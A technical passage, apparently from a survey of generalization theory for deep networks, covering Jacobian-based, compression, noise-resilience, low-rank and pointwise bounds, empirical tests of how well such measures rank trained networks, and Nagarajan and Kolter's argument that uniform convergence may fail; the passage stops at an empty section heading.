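The augmented loss must also have a small cover, so it must change slowly when the signal at any one layer changes. Wei and Ma first tried indicators for the length of each signal and for the derivative of the loss with respect to each signal. This fails because the indicators depend on the signals. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to an early layer is a product of the Jacobians of all the later layers, and every factor changes when the early signal changes. These indicators don't limit how fast the factors change.

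Their solution is to add an indicator for the Jacobian between every pair of layers. If activations count as separate layers, a network with ten weight matrices has 19 layers and 190 such Jacobians, including those of single layers. To see why this is enough, suppose a change in the signal turns the Jacobians $J_1$ and $J_2$ of two successive layers into $J_1'$ and $J_2'$. Their product changes by

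$$J_2'J_1'-J_2J_1=J_2'\,(J_1'-J_1)+(J_2'-J_2)\,J_1.$$

Each term contains the change in one layer's Jacobian, multiplied by a Jacobian that an indicator already bounds. For longer products, the same identity gives one term per layer, and the factors before and after the changed layer are also Jacobians between pairs of layers. Wherever one of these Jacobians is too large, its indicator is zero and the loss is constant.

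The proof must still limit the change in a single layer's Jacobian, which is why the theorem needs a smooth activation. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent changes by at most 0.77 times the change in its input. The slope of a ReLU, however, jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so an arbitrarily small change in the signal can change the Jacobian by a fixed amount.

The proof also has to approximate the Jacobians along with the signals. This adds a second set of covers, whose size depends on the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm $\|W_j\|_{1,1}$. Let $t\ge1$ be the greatest length of any training input or hidden signal, and let $\kappa\ge1$ be the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between two layers on the training data. In simplified form, the theorem states that a network that classifies every training example with margin at least $\gamma$ has a test error of at most

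$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\big(\frac\kappa\gamma+d^3\kappa^2\big)\,t\,\big(1+\sum_j\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}+d^2\kappa\,\big(1+\sum_j\|W_j\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt m}+d\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}m}\right).$$

The term $d^3\kappa^2$ comes from the indicators. A typical contribution has three Jacobian limits in its numerator and one in its denominator, which gives $\kappa^2$ when all the limits equal $\kappa$. There are on the order of $d^3$ ways to choose the first layer, the last layer and the layer that changes. The full theorem keeps every limit separate and gives a tighter bound.

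The bound no longer contains a product over the layers. This does not contradict the lower bounds for norm-based classes, because $\kappa$ and $t$ are extra information about the network and the data. However, the bound that uses this information is large at moderate depths. The table uses the matrices of the numerical example, doubled so that each has spectral norm 2, and assumes a smooth activation with $t=1$, $\kappa=2$ and $\gamma=1$. The value of $\kappa$ cannot be smaller, because a weight matrix is itself the Jacobian of one layer. The sizes omit constants and logarithms.

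| Depth | Covering bound with spectral norms | Simplified theorem with measured norms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,900 | 34,000 |
| 20 | 8.4 million | 640,000 |
| 40 | $2.5\times10^{13}$ | 13 million |

The measured version grows polynomially with depth and wins by a wide margin at 40 layers, but neither bound is anywhere near 1.

### Do the measured quantities matter in practice?

Wei and Ma trained a 16-layer WideResNet, an image classifier with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. For each training example, they multiplied the length of the signal after each of three blocks by the norm of the output's Jacobian with respect to that signal, added up the products and divided by the margin. The largest values of this ratio were far higher without batch normalization, so normalization helps by this measure on these training examples. Worst-case analyses of normalization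 layers can suggest either that they help or that they hurt.

They also compared networks with 10, 16, 22 and 28 layers. The leading term of their bound grew more slowly with depth than the product of spectral norms did. This comparison leaves out the theorem's other terms, including those with $d^3$.

Wei and Ma also tested whether reducing the Jacobians improves accuracy. They added a penalty on the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to certain hidden signals, applied only where that squared length was at least 0.1. Since the margin is a single number, its gradient is a vector and takes little computation. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 from single training runs.

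| Training setting | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| No data augmentation | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 6.20% | 5.57% |

The penalty helped in all three settings. Wei and Ma note that networks usually generalize less well in the first two. None of the penalized networks matched the 4.43% of an ordinary network with batch normalization, data augmentation and the usual learning rate. The results suggest that smaller Jacobians are useful when other forms of regularization are missing. The results are weaker evidence for the bound, since penalizing the Jacobians could help for reasons the proof does not capture.

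### Compressing the network

A network that responds weakly to noise can also be simplified. Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Behnam Neyshabur and Yi Zhang used this idea in their 2018 paper *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. If the effect of small errors in the weights fades through the later layers, one can replace the weights with a much shorter description and barely change the outputs on the training data. Counting the parameters of the shorter description then gives a bound without the product of spectral norms.

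However, the guarantee covers only the compressed network. Extending it to the original would require knowing that the two networks also agree on new inputs, but the resilience to noise that justifies the compression has been checked only on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, proved that this resilience generalizes to new inputs.

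### Carrying conditions from training data to new data

Nagarajan and Kolter start from the PAC-Bayes inequality, which bounds the error of a network with random noise in its weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro extended the guarantee to the network without noise by showing that a typical noise vector changes the output only slightly on every possible input at once. This requirement introduces the product of spectral norms into the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter need only that, for each given input, most noise vectors change the output slightly. A few noise vectors may therefore change the output substantially on any particular input, and these may differ between inputs.

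Whether noise does little harm at an input depends on conditions that one can check there:

- The signals in the hidden layers are short.
- The Jacobians between layers have small spectral norms and short rows.
- Every pre-activation, meaning the value that enters a ReLU, is far enough from zero.

On an input that meets the last condition, the noise does not switch any unit on or off, so its effect is easy to follow through the layers.

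The proof treats the conditions in order, from the first layer to the last, and gives each one a safety margin like the classification margin. If the earlier conditions hold at an input, noise changes the quantity in the next condition only slightly. Since that condition holds on the training data with a margin, most noisy networks also satisfy it there, with a slightly smaller margin. The PAC-Bayes inequality then shows that most noisy networks satisfy it on most new inputs. On those inputs noise changes the quantity only slightly, so the original network must also satisfy the condition, with the remaining margin.

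This establishes one more condition on new data, and the argument moves on to the next. The final condition is that the correct class has the highest score, which gives the bound on the test error. Each step uses up one PAC-Bayes inequality, and the number of steps is proportional to the depth. With the prior centred at the initial weights, the result is

$$L(f)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{d\,\|W-W^0\|_F}{\sigma\sqrt m}\right),$$

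where $\|W-W^0\|_F$ is the distance that all the weights together have moved and $\sigma$ is the largest noise level that the conditions tolerate. The inverse $1/\sigma$ is about $\sqrt h$ times the largest of five terms. They correspond to the signal lengths, the pre-activations, the output, and the rows and spectral norms of the Jacobians.

### The smallest pre-activation

Nagarajan and Kolter measured these terms for networks of width 40 trained on MNIST. The four terms that do not involve pre-activations were typically between 1 and 100 and grew with depth like $1.57^d$. The corresponding term with the product of spectral norms reached between $10^3$ and $10^5$ and grew like $2.15^d$. Both grew exponentially in this experiment, but at these rates 20 additional layers would multiply the former by about 8,000 and the latter by about 4.5 million.

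The pre-activation term is proportional to the inverse of the smallest absolute pre-activation anywhere in the network on any training example. Some units always have pre-activations very close to zero, so at most depths this term made the bound orders of magnitude larger than the bounds with products of spectral norms. However, the bound grew more slowly with depth, and it was the smallest at 28 layers, in 12 training runs with somewhat different settings.

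In the numerical example, nine hidden layers of 100 units and 50,000 examples give 45 million pre-activations. If their absolute values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would be about $2\times10^{-8}$. As the number of examples $m$ increases, the expected minimum would shrink like $1/m$, so the bound would grow like $\sqrt m$ if everything else stayed the same.

The term is large mainly because of units with small pre-activations. When Nagarajan and Kolter left out the half of the units in each layer with the smallest pre-activations, it fell to about 100. Leaving out the 5% of training examples with the smallest values gave about $10^4$. Neither figure leads to a valid bound, but both suggest that a proof that lets a few units switch on or off could give a far tighter one. Finding such a proof is the main problem Nagarajan and Kolter leave open.

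Wei and Ma's method has the same problem. It also works for ReLU networks with an added indicator that switches off the loss where a pre-activation is too small, but the bound then contains the inverse of the smallest pre-activation. Smooth activations avoid this inverse but introduce the extra factor of $\kappa$.

### Low rank without multiplying ranks

Other properties of the trained network can be measured without data. One is the rank of its weight matrices, which training often keeps low, at least approximately. Bounds that use products of Frobenius norms benefit little from low rank, because their dependence on rank multiplies across layers.

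Peeling cannot do better by limiting the spectral norm and the rank together. After the first step of peeling, only the length of one random vector matters, and the matrix that stretches a single vector most can always have rank one. A limit on the rank therefore changes nothing. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by giving every output coordinate its own random numbers. They then add layers with a chain rule that Andreas Maurer proved in 2016. According to this rule, the complexity after a new layer is at most

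- a constant $C_1$ times the layer's spectral norm times the complexity before it, plus
- another constant times the largest distance between two possible sets of signals entering the layer, times a factor of about $\|W_j\|_F\sqrt h$.

The rank enters through the second part, which the rule adds at each layer instead of multiplying. The resulting complexity is of order

$$C_1^d\,B\left(\prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j\|\right)d\,r\,\sqrt{\frac hm}.$$

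If the matrices in the numerical example have four singular values of 1 and the rest 0, this is 1.8 without the factor $C_1^d$, compared with 2.8 for the covering bound. One step of the proof is looser than necessary because Pinto and colleagues include a factor of $\sqrt r$ in the distance between two sets of signals, although the product of spectral norms limits the length of every signal regardless of rank. Removing this factor changes $r$ to $\sqrt r$ and lowers the rough size to 0.9.

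Antoine Ledent, Rodrigo Alves and Yunwen Lei estimate in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) that $C_1$ is at least 11, so nine applications of the chain rule multiply the bound by more than two billion. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that the exponential factor comes from their method of proof, as did the factor of $2^d$ in the first peeling bound, which a later proof removed.

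### Between counting parameters and measuring norms

Ledent and colleagues obtained a rank-based bound without such a factor, which also covers matrices that are only approximately low-rank. They use the sum $\sum_k s_k^p$ over the singular values $s_k$ of a matrix, for any $p$ between 0 and 2. The $p$-th root of this sum is the Schatten $p$-norm, or a quasi-norm when $p<1$, because the triangle inequality fails. At $p=2$ the sum is the squared Frobenius norm. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum approaches the rank, because the term for each non-zero singular value approaches 1.

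The proof splits each matrix at a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the sum is at most $M^p$. At most $(M/\tau)^p$ singular values can exceed $\tau$, so the part of the matrix that belongs to them has low rank, and one can cover it by counting parameters. The rest has a squared Frobenius norm of at most $h\tau^2$, and a norm-based cover is small. For an $h\times h$ matrix, inputs of length at most 1 and an error of $\varepsilon$, the logarithms of the two covering numbers add up to about

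$$h\left(\frac M\tau\right)^p+\frac{h\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. A high threshold makes the first part cheap and the second expensive. The two are equal when $\tau=M^{p/(p+2)}\varepsilon^{2/(p+2)}$, which gives $h(M/\varepsilon)^{2p/(p+2)}$. At $p=0$ this does not depend on $\varepsilon$ at all, as in parameter counting, and at $p=2$ it is $hM/\varepsilon$.

For a whole network, write $r_j=\sum_k(s_k/s_1)^p$ for the softened rank of layer $j$, where $s_1$ is its largest singular value. With the same $p$ in every layer and reference matrices equal to zero, the main term of the bound is

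$$\tilde O\left(\Big(\frac d\gamma\Big)^{\frac p{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac dm\,\sum_{j=1}^d\Big(B\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\,r_j^{\frac2{p+2}}\,h^{1+\frac p{p+2}}}\;\right).$$

At $p=0$ the bound depends on the product of spectral norms only through its logarithm. The required number of examples is then of order $h\,r\,d^2$, where one factor of $d$ comes from this logarithm, compared with $h^2d^2$ when one counts all the weights. At $p=2$ the bound depends on the square root of the product. The bound holds for all values of $p$ at once, and $p$ can differ between layers, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training.

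The table shows the effect of this choice in the numerical example. The matrices in all three rows have spectral norm 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 2. The sizes are rough and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Singular values of every matrix | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 1, the rest 0 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Four of 1, ninety-six of 0.01 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
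| One of 1, ninety-nine of 0.17 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

For matrices of exact rank 4, the bound is about a third of the covering bound, which is 2.8. Adding tiny singular values makes the rank useless, but an intermediate $p$ recovers part of the improvement. When the small singular values are as large as 0.17, no choice of $p$ gives a smaller bound than parameter counting. The covering bound is still smaller in the last two rows, so this method improves on the covering bound only when the matrices are quite close to low rank.

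Linear networks give a theoretical reason to expect small values of $p$ to be relevant. The weight matrices of a linear network of depth $d$ multiply to a single matrix $A$ with singular values $s_k$. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given $A$ is $d\sum_ks_k^{2/d}$. Weight decay in a deep linear network therefore penalizes the softened rank of $A$ with $p=2/d$. A singular value of 0.01 adds 40% as much to the penalty as a singular value of 1 at depth 10, and 91% as much at depth 100. Similar results hold for ReLU networks only under special conditions.

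Ledent and colleagues also combine their bound with the augmented losses of Wei and Ma. For layer $j$, the combined bound replaces the spectral norms of the earlier layers with the largest measured norm of that layer's input, but keeps the spectral norms of layer $j$ and the later layers.

Another way to use narrow signals is to group the layers. In a 2025 paper, Arthur Jacot, Seok Hoan Choi and Yuxiao Wen studied "accordion networks", which alternate between wide and narrow layers. Each stretch from one narrow layer to the next is a subnetwork with one wide hidden layer. Their bound still contains a product, but of the Lipschitz constants of these subnetworks instead of the spectral norms of all the matrices. This helps when the two matrices of a subnetwork stretch different directions, since its Lipschitz constant can then be much smaller than the product of their norms.

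### A separate dimension for every trained network

Shaojie Li and Yunbei Xu take the idea of measuring the trained network furthest in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). A covering number describes a whole class, including its most complicated members. They instead assign a complexity to each network $f$. Fix a prior $\pi$ before seeing the data, and let $\pi_\varepsilon(f)$ be the probability that it gives to networks within distance $\varepsilon$ of $f$, where the distance is the root-mean-square difference between their losses. With high probability, every $f$ has a generalization gap of at most a constant times

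$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon(f))}m},$$

plus a small term for the failure probability. If the prior gives equal weight to $N$ networks and a thousand of them behave almost like $f$, the complexity is $\ln(N/1000)$ instead of $\ln N$. A network in a crowded region, where many settings of the weights give nearly the same predictions, is therefore simple. One can also choose $\varepsilon$ separately for each trained network.

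For a deep network, we need to know how many directions in weight space noticeably change the predictions. Let $F_{j-1}$ be the matrix whose columns are the inputs to layer $j$ on the training examples. Changing $W_j$ to $W_j'$ changes the layer's outputs before the activation by $(W_j'-W_j)F_{j-1}$. If the inputs span only a few directions, weight changes orthogonal to these have no effect on those outputs. The eigenvalues $\lambda_{j,1}\ge\lambda_{j,2}\ge\cdots$ of $F_{j-1}F_{j-1}^\top$ measure how large the inputs are along each eigenvector.

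Let $K_j$ be a limit on how much the later layers amplify a change near the trained weights, and let $R$ be a constant times the Frobenius norm of all the weights together. The effective rank $r_j$ is the number of eigenvalues with $dK_j^2R^2\lambda_{j,k}\ge m\varepsilon^2/2$, so weaker directions do not count. The pointwise Riemannian dimension is then essentially

$$\sum_{j=1}^d(h_j+h_{j-1})\cdot\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{r_j}\ln\frac{8\,dK_j^2R^2\lambda_{j,k}}{m\varepsilon^2},$$

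where $h_{j-1}$ and $h_j$ are the widths before and after layer $j$. (The name comes from Riemannian geometry, where the way to measure distance varies from point to point.) The factor $h_j$ counts the weights that act on the occupied directions. The factor $h_{j-1}$ pays for specifying which directions these are, since the prior cannot know them in advance. In a layer with 4,096 units on both sides and an effective rank of 12, the two factors together count about 98,000 directions, while the layer has 16.8 million weights.

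The amplification by later layers appears only inside a logarithm, as it does in parameter-counting bounds. Li and Xu show how this dependence relates to products of norms. Since $\ln(1+x)\le x$, each logarithm $\ln(1+x)$ can be replaced with $x$. The sum of the eigenvalues then becomes the sum of the squared signal lengths, and bounding these lengths and the $K_j$ by spectral norms gives a bound much like the PAC-Bayes bound. The replacement makes the bound much looser when $x$ is large, since $\ln(1+x)$ is only about 14 at $x=10^6$.

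The theorem that holds without extra conditions uses the eigenvalues for the training data and the unknown distribution combined, so its bound cannot be computed from the training set alone. A second theorem uses only the training data, but it requires that new inputs produce signals not much stronger than the training signals in the occupied directions, and almost no signal outside them. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that their own conditions carry over from the training data to new inputs, but Li and Xu leave the corresponding proof as an open problem.

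They computed the dimension for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and for ResNets on CIFAR-10, using products of spectral norms in place of $K_j$. The first two hidden layers of the fully connected networks always had 2,048 units, and the width of the others varied. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each type. Its fifth column is the square root of the ratio of the dimension to the number of training examples, which is roughly the size of the complexity term.

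| Network | Weights | VC estimate | Riemannian dimension | Rough size | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 6.0 million | $9.3\times10^8$ | $6.4\times10^7$ | 33 | 2.1 points |
| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 115 million | $2.1\times10^{10}$ | $4.8\times10^7$ | 28 | 2.1 points |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | $6.7\times10^7$ | $8.8\times10^6$ | 13 | 7.5 points |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | $2.7\times10^9$ | $2.6\times10^6$ | 7.2 | 5.8 points |

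Li and Xu report that the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky takes values between $2\times10^{15}$ and $1.5\times10^{16}$ for the fully connected networks. The Riemannian dimension is smaller by a factor of 37 million to 305 million. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a generalization bound depends on the square root of a dimension. The Riemannian dimension is also smaller than the VC estimate, by a factor of 14 for the narrowest fully connected network and about 1,000 for ResNet-110.

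All the rough sizes are still well above 1, even without constants. In 12 of the 13 networks that Li and Xu tested, the dimension was also larger than the number of weights, partly because a layer whose signals occupy every direction counts twice, once for each width, and each count is multiplied by a logarithm. The early layers were like this. In the narrowest fully connected network, the signals in both 2,048-unit layers had an effective rank of 2,048.

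The dimension fell by a quarter as the fully connected networks grew from 6 to 115 million weights. Li and Xu attribute this to stronger compression of the signals in larger networks. In the last hidden layers the effective rank was between 12 and 15 at almost every width, and in the second 2,048-unit layer it dropped from 2,048 to 1,009. However, their figures suggest that the dimension also fell because the logarithms in the formula shrank. The number of counted directions, found by multiplying each effective rank by the two widths, rose from about 14.8 million in the narrowest network to 17.7 million in the widest, which would have raised the dimension on its own.

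The decline was steeper for the ResNets, where the measured gap fell too. But the theorem covers fully connected networks without skip connections, and the effective ranks of the deepest ResNets are hard to interpret. In ResNet-110 they were zero in most layers, including the input layer. In a plain network without offsets, setting the first weight matrix to zero makes every score zero. An effective rank of zero at the input would mean that this changes the scores by less than the permitted error $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ would be larger than the size of any score. An error that large would make the first term of the bound useless, however small the dimension became.

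## What measurements on trained networks show

A generalization bound can fall short in practice by exceeding 1, by ranking networks in the wrong order, or by failing to shrink as the training set grows. Norm-based bounds for deep networks far exceed 1. Graf and colleagues computed a value of $10^{10}$ for a ResNet18-type network on CIFAR-10, and the path norm in Gonon and colleagues' bound was about $10^{30}$ for an 18-layer network on ImageNet. A common defence is that the proofs lose large constant factors and that norms may still be the right thing to measure. This defence can be tested by checking how a bound ranks networks and how fast it shrinks with more training data, because a constant factor affects neither.

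### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues ran the first such checks on their own bound. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with step size 0.01, without weight decay, batch normalization or any other regularization. On CIFAR-10, they compared the generalization gap after each epoch with the product of the spectral norms, using both true and random labels. The two quantities rose together, and both were larger for random labels. The Euclidean norm of all the weights did not follow the gap in this way.

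The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth. To include the rest of the bound, Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the margin of every training example to

$$\frac{\sqrt m\;\mathrm{margin}(f,x,y)}{B\,R_W},$$

where $R_W$ is the spectral complexity and $B$ the root-mean-square length of the inputs. For a threshold $t$ on this scale, the complexity term of the bound is $1/t$, apart from constants and logarithms, and the training term is the fraction of examples with a normalized margin of at most $t$. If one network's normalized margins lie to the right of another's, its bound is therefore smaller whatever threshold one chooses.

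The raw margins on CIFAR-10 looked similar for true and random labels, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels. With true labels, normalized margins were much larger on MNIST, the easier task, than on CIFAR-10. With random labels, they were slightly smaller on MNIST. During training, the distribution of normalized margins stabilized even though the weights kept growing, and weight decay hardly changed it.

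All these figures use the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm from the preprint, not the (2,1) norm of the published theorem. Bartlett and colleagues repeated the experiments with the (2,1) and Frobenius norms and found negligible differences. The results therefore support using the product of spectral norms and the margin more than they support any particular layer factor. They also show trends rather than sizes, since the plot of Lipschitz constants rescales the curves so that the two for random labels meet.

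Distinguishing networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels is also a fairly easy test, because their generalization gaps are so far apart. In practice, people choose between networks trained on the same true labels, whose gaps differ much less.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on this harder problem. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. This gave $3^7=2{,}187$ networks. Repetitions and a second data set, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 so that differences in training loss would not help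 to predict the generalization gap.

One score Jiang and colleagues used is Kendall's $\tau$, the fraction of network pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the fraction it puts in the wrong order. It runs from $-1$ to 1. But a measure can score well by tracking a single hyperparameter. In this collection, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a $\tau$ of 0.362. They therefore also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. Averaging over the groups and then over the seven hyperparameters gives a score called $\Psi$, which is only 0.11 for the depth-tracking measure.

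The last column of the table gives the average share of pairs in the wrong order, $(1-\Psi)/2$, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would average 50%.

| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, measured from initialization | −0.576 | −0.508 | 75% |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.482 | 74% |
| Spectral bound, measured from zero | −0.537 | −0.434 | 72% |
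| Frobenius distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | 67% |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 58% |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.297 | 0.117 | 44% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 34% |
| PAC-Bayes measure with measured noise tolerance | 0.293 | 0.360 | 32% |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 | 24% |

The spectral measures ranked networks much less accurately than chance. Their negative scores undermine the idea that the product of spectral norms controls the generalization gap, but they do not refute the theorem, since an upper bound can be valid and still rank networks badly.

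Part of the failure comes from depth. The deeper networks in this collection generalized better, but their products of spectral norms were larger. Jiang and colleagues also tried $d$ times the $d$-th root of the product of squared norms, where $d$ is the depth. This change keeps networks of equal depth in the same order, but it raised the score for depth from $-0.909$ to $+0.909$. The scores for the other six hyperparameters stayed negative, including $-0.724$ for dropout and $-0.722$ for the learning rate.

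Increasing dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually reduced the generalization gap but increased the norms. Noise in training seems to help generalization while moving the weights further, and a bound based on norms reflects only the movement of the weights.

The best measure in the table is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to their sizes, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction. It contains no product over layers. The path norm also did fairly well, with a positive score for every hyperparameter. But this appears to be the $L^2$ version, which can become tiny simply because a network has many layers and paths, and that was an advantage in a collection where depth helped.

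### The worst case instead of the average

Because an average can hide systematic failures, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, scored each of 24 measures by its worst sign-error across a set of "environments". An environment is a pair of training configurations that differ in one respect, such as three blocks of layers against four. The sign-error is the share of comparisons between runs in which a measure ranks the two networks in the wrong order. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, data set and training-set size, ten times each, and dropped comparisons in which the two generalization gaps differed by less than the measurement noise.

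In about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time. Judged by its worst environment, no measure beats a coin flip. This criterion is severe, because a single bad environment is enough to fail, but many measures failed in most environments when depth changed. Width was hard to test because changing it affected the generalization gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the noise filter.

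In Dziugaite and colleagues' experiments, the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures again did well on average, and the product of spectral norms did poorly. But norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found strongly negative scores for spectral measures on that test. The two collections of networks differ in several ways, including the use of dropout, which was in most of Jiang and colleagues' networks but none of Dziugaite and colleagues'.

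Linear classifiers show why such results can depend on the training procedure. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by 10 changes none of its predictions, so the norm has no direct effect on the test error. The norm is informative about that error only if training picks the smallest weights that reach a given margin. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a valid bound may rely on a link between norm and error that changing the training procedure can break.

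Both comparisons used small convolutional networks on $32\times32$ images and are now several years old. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in a harder setting. They trained three types of convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted or slightly perturbed versions of the test images. Sharpness measures were the most consistent across clean and altered images, while norm and margin measures gave mixed results. Some measures that looked weak on clean images were more useful on altered ones, so a good score in one setting did not guarantee the same in the other.

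Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. They scored each choice by its normalized regret, which is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap in its set on the altered images and 1 if it has the largest.

| Way of choosing a network | Mean normalized regret |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by the distance from initialization | 0.132 |
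| Size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 |
| Training loss | 0.195 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |

The second row is a kind of Lipschitz measurement, but it measures how steep the loss is at actual images, whereas a product of spectral norms bounds how steep the network could be anywhere. The advantage over held-out accuracy is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (0.088 to 0.189 against 0.111 to 0.255). A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a network can do about equally badly on training and altered images.

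### Bounds that grow with the training set

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined how the bounds change with the number of training examples $m$. They trained fully connected networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with batch size 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, and the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. These increases outweighed the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the bounds, so both the covering bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$.

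The table converts the measured exponents into the effect of ten times as much data.

| Setting | Norm-based bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, one example per step | at least 4.8 times as large | 0.37 times |
| The same with 32 examples per step | 0.59 times | 0.36 times |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.86 times | 0.45 times |

The growth is therefore not universal, but in each of these settings the bounds improved far more slowly than the test error, if at all. Dziugaite and colleagues likewise found that most measures correctly predicted a smaller generalization gap with more data. The exceptions included products of Frobenius norms, which sometimes grew with the training set in shallow, narrow networks.

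Even with a larger margin threshold, the bounds grow with the number of training examples $m$. When the threshold was the median training margin, they grew like $m^{0.48}$, and half the training examples then count as errors. With 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly reduced the test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with dropout. Bounds based on counting parameters are also loose, but they shrink like $1/\sqrt m$.

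The margins could have been the cause. A network might raise its scores in a tiny region around each training example, which would make the training margins much larger than those on new data without changing many predictions. Any bound on the difference between the two margins would then have to be large. Nagarajan and Kolter checked for this effect, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports no strong evidence that it explains the problem. They then turned to uniform convergence, the principle behind nearly all of these bounds.

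### A class of trained networks only

After the random-label experiments, the obvious remedy was to apply uniform convergence to a smaller class. Nagarajan and Kolter made the class as small as possible. For a fixed data distribution and training algorithm, they discarded an unlikely fraction $\delta$ of all possible training sets and kept only the predictors that the algorithm produces from the remaining sets. The tightest uniform bound is then the largest value of $|L(f)-\hat L_S(f)|$ over every predictor $f$ in this class and every remaining training set $S$. The drawback is that $f$ may have been trained on a set other than $S$.

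Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The first part carries the label: $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The second part is pure noise, with $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $m$. One step of gradient descent from zero, with learning rate 1, gives the weights

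$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,x_{2,i},$$

where $x_{2,i}$ is the noise part of example $i$. The first part contributes $y\,w_1^\top x_1=4$ to every margin. What the second part contributes depends on whether $w_2$ already contains the input's noise.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| A training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
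| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

If $D=1{,}000m$, the noise contribution on new examples has a standard deviation of about 1, and the test error is about 0.004%. Yet the classifier gets every training example wrong if the sign of the example's noise part is flipped.

Let $S'$ be the training set $S$ with all its noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is as likely as $S$. If we discard at most a quarter of the training sets, $S$ and $S'$ are both kept with probability at least one half. The class therefore contains a classifier, trained on some $S$, that has a test error of almost 0 but an error of 1 on $S'$, which was also kept. Any uniform bound for this class must be close to 1, even though every classifier in it could have a very low test error.

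The usual norm bound for linear predictors fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt m$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so $MB/(\gamma\sqrt m)\approx0.94$ for every $m$. More data doesn't reduce this ratio because the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to $\sqrt m$.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in an ordinarily trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The network classified points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell like $m^{-0.5}$ as the training set size $m$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They moved each training point straight to the other sphere and switched its label. The new data set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. Near each training point, the boundary between the classes lay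 beyond the other sphere, which is only 0.1 away. Random test points almost never fall in these small regions.

They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations around the training data.

### Replies to the argument

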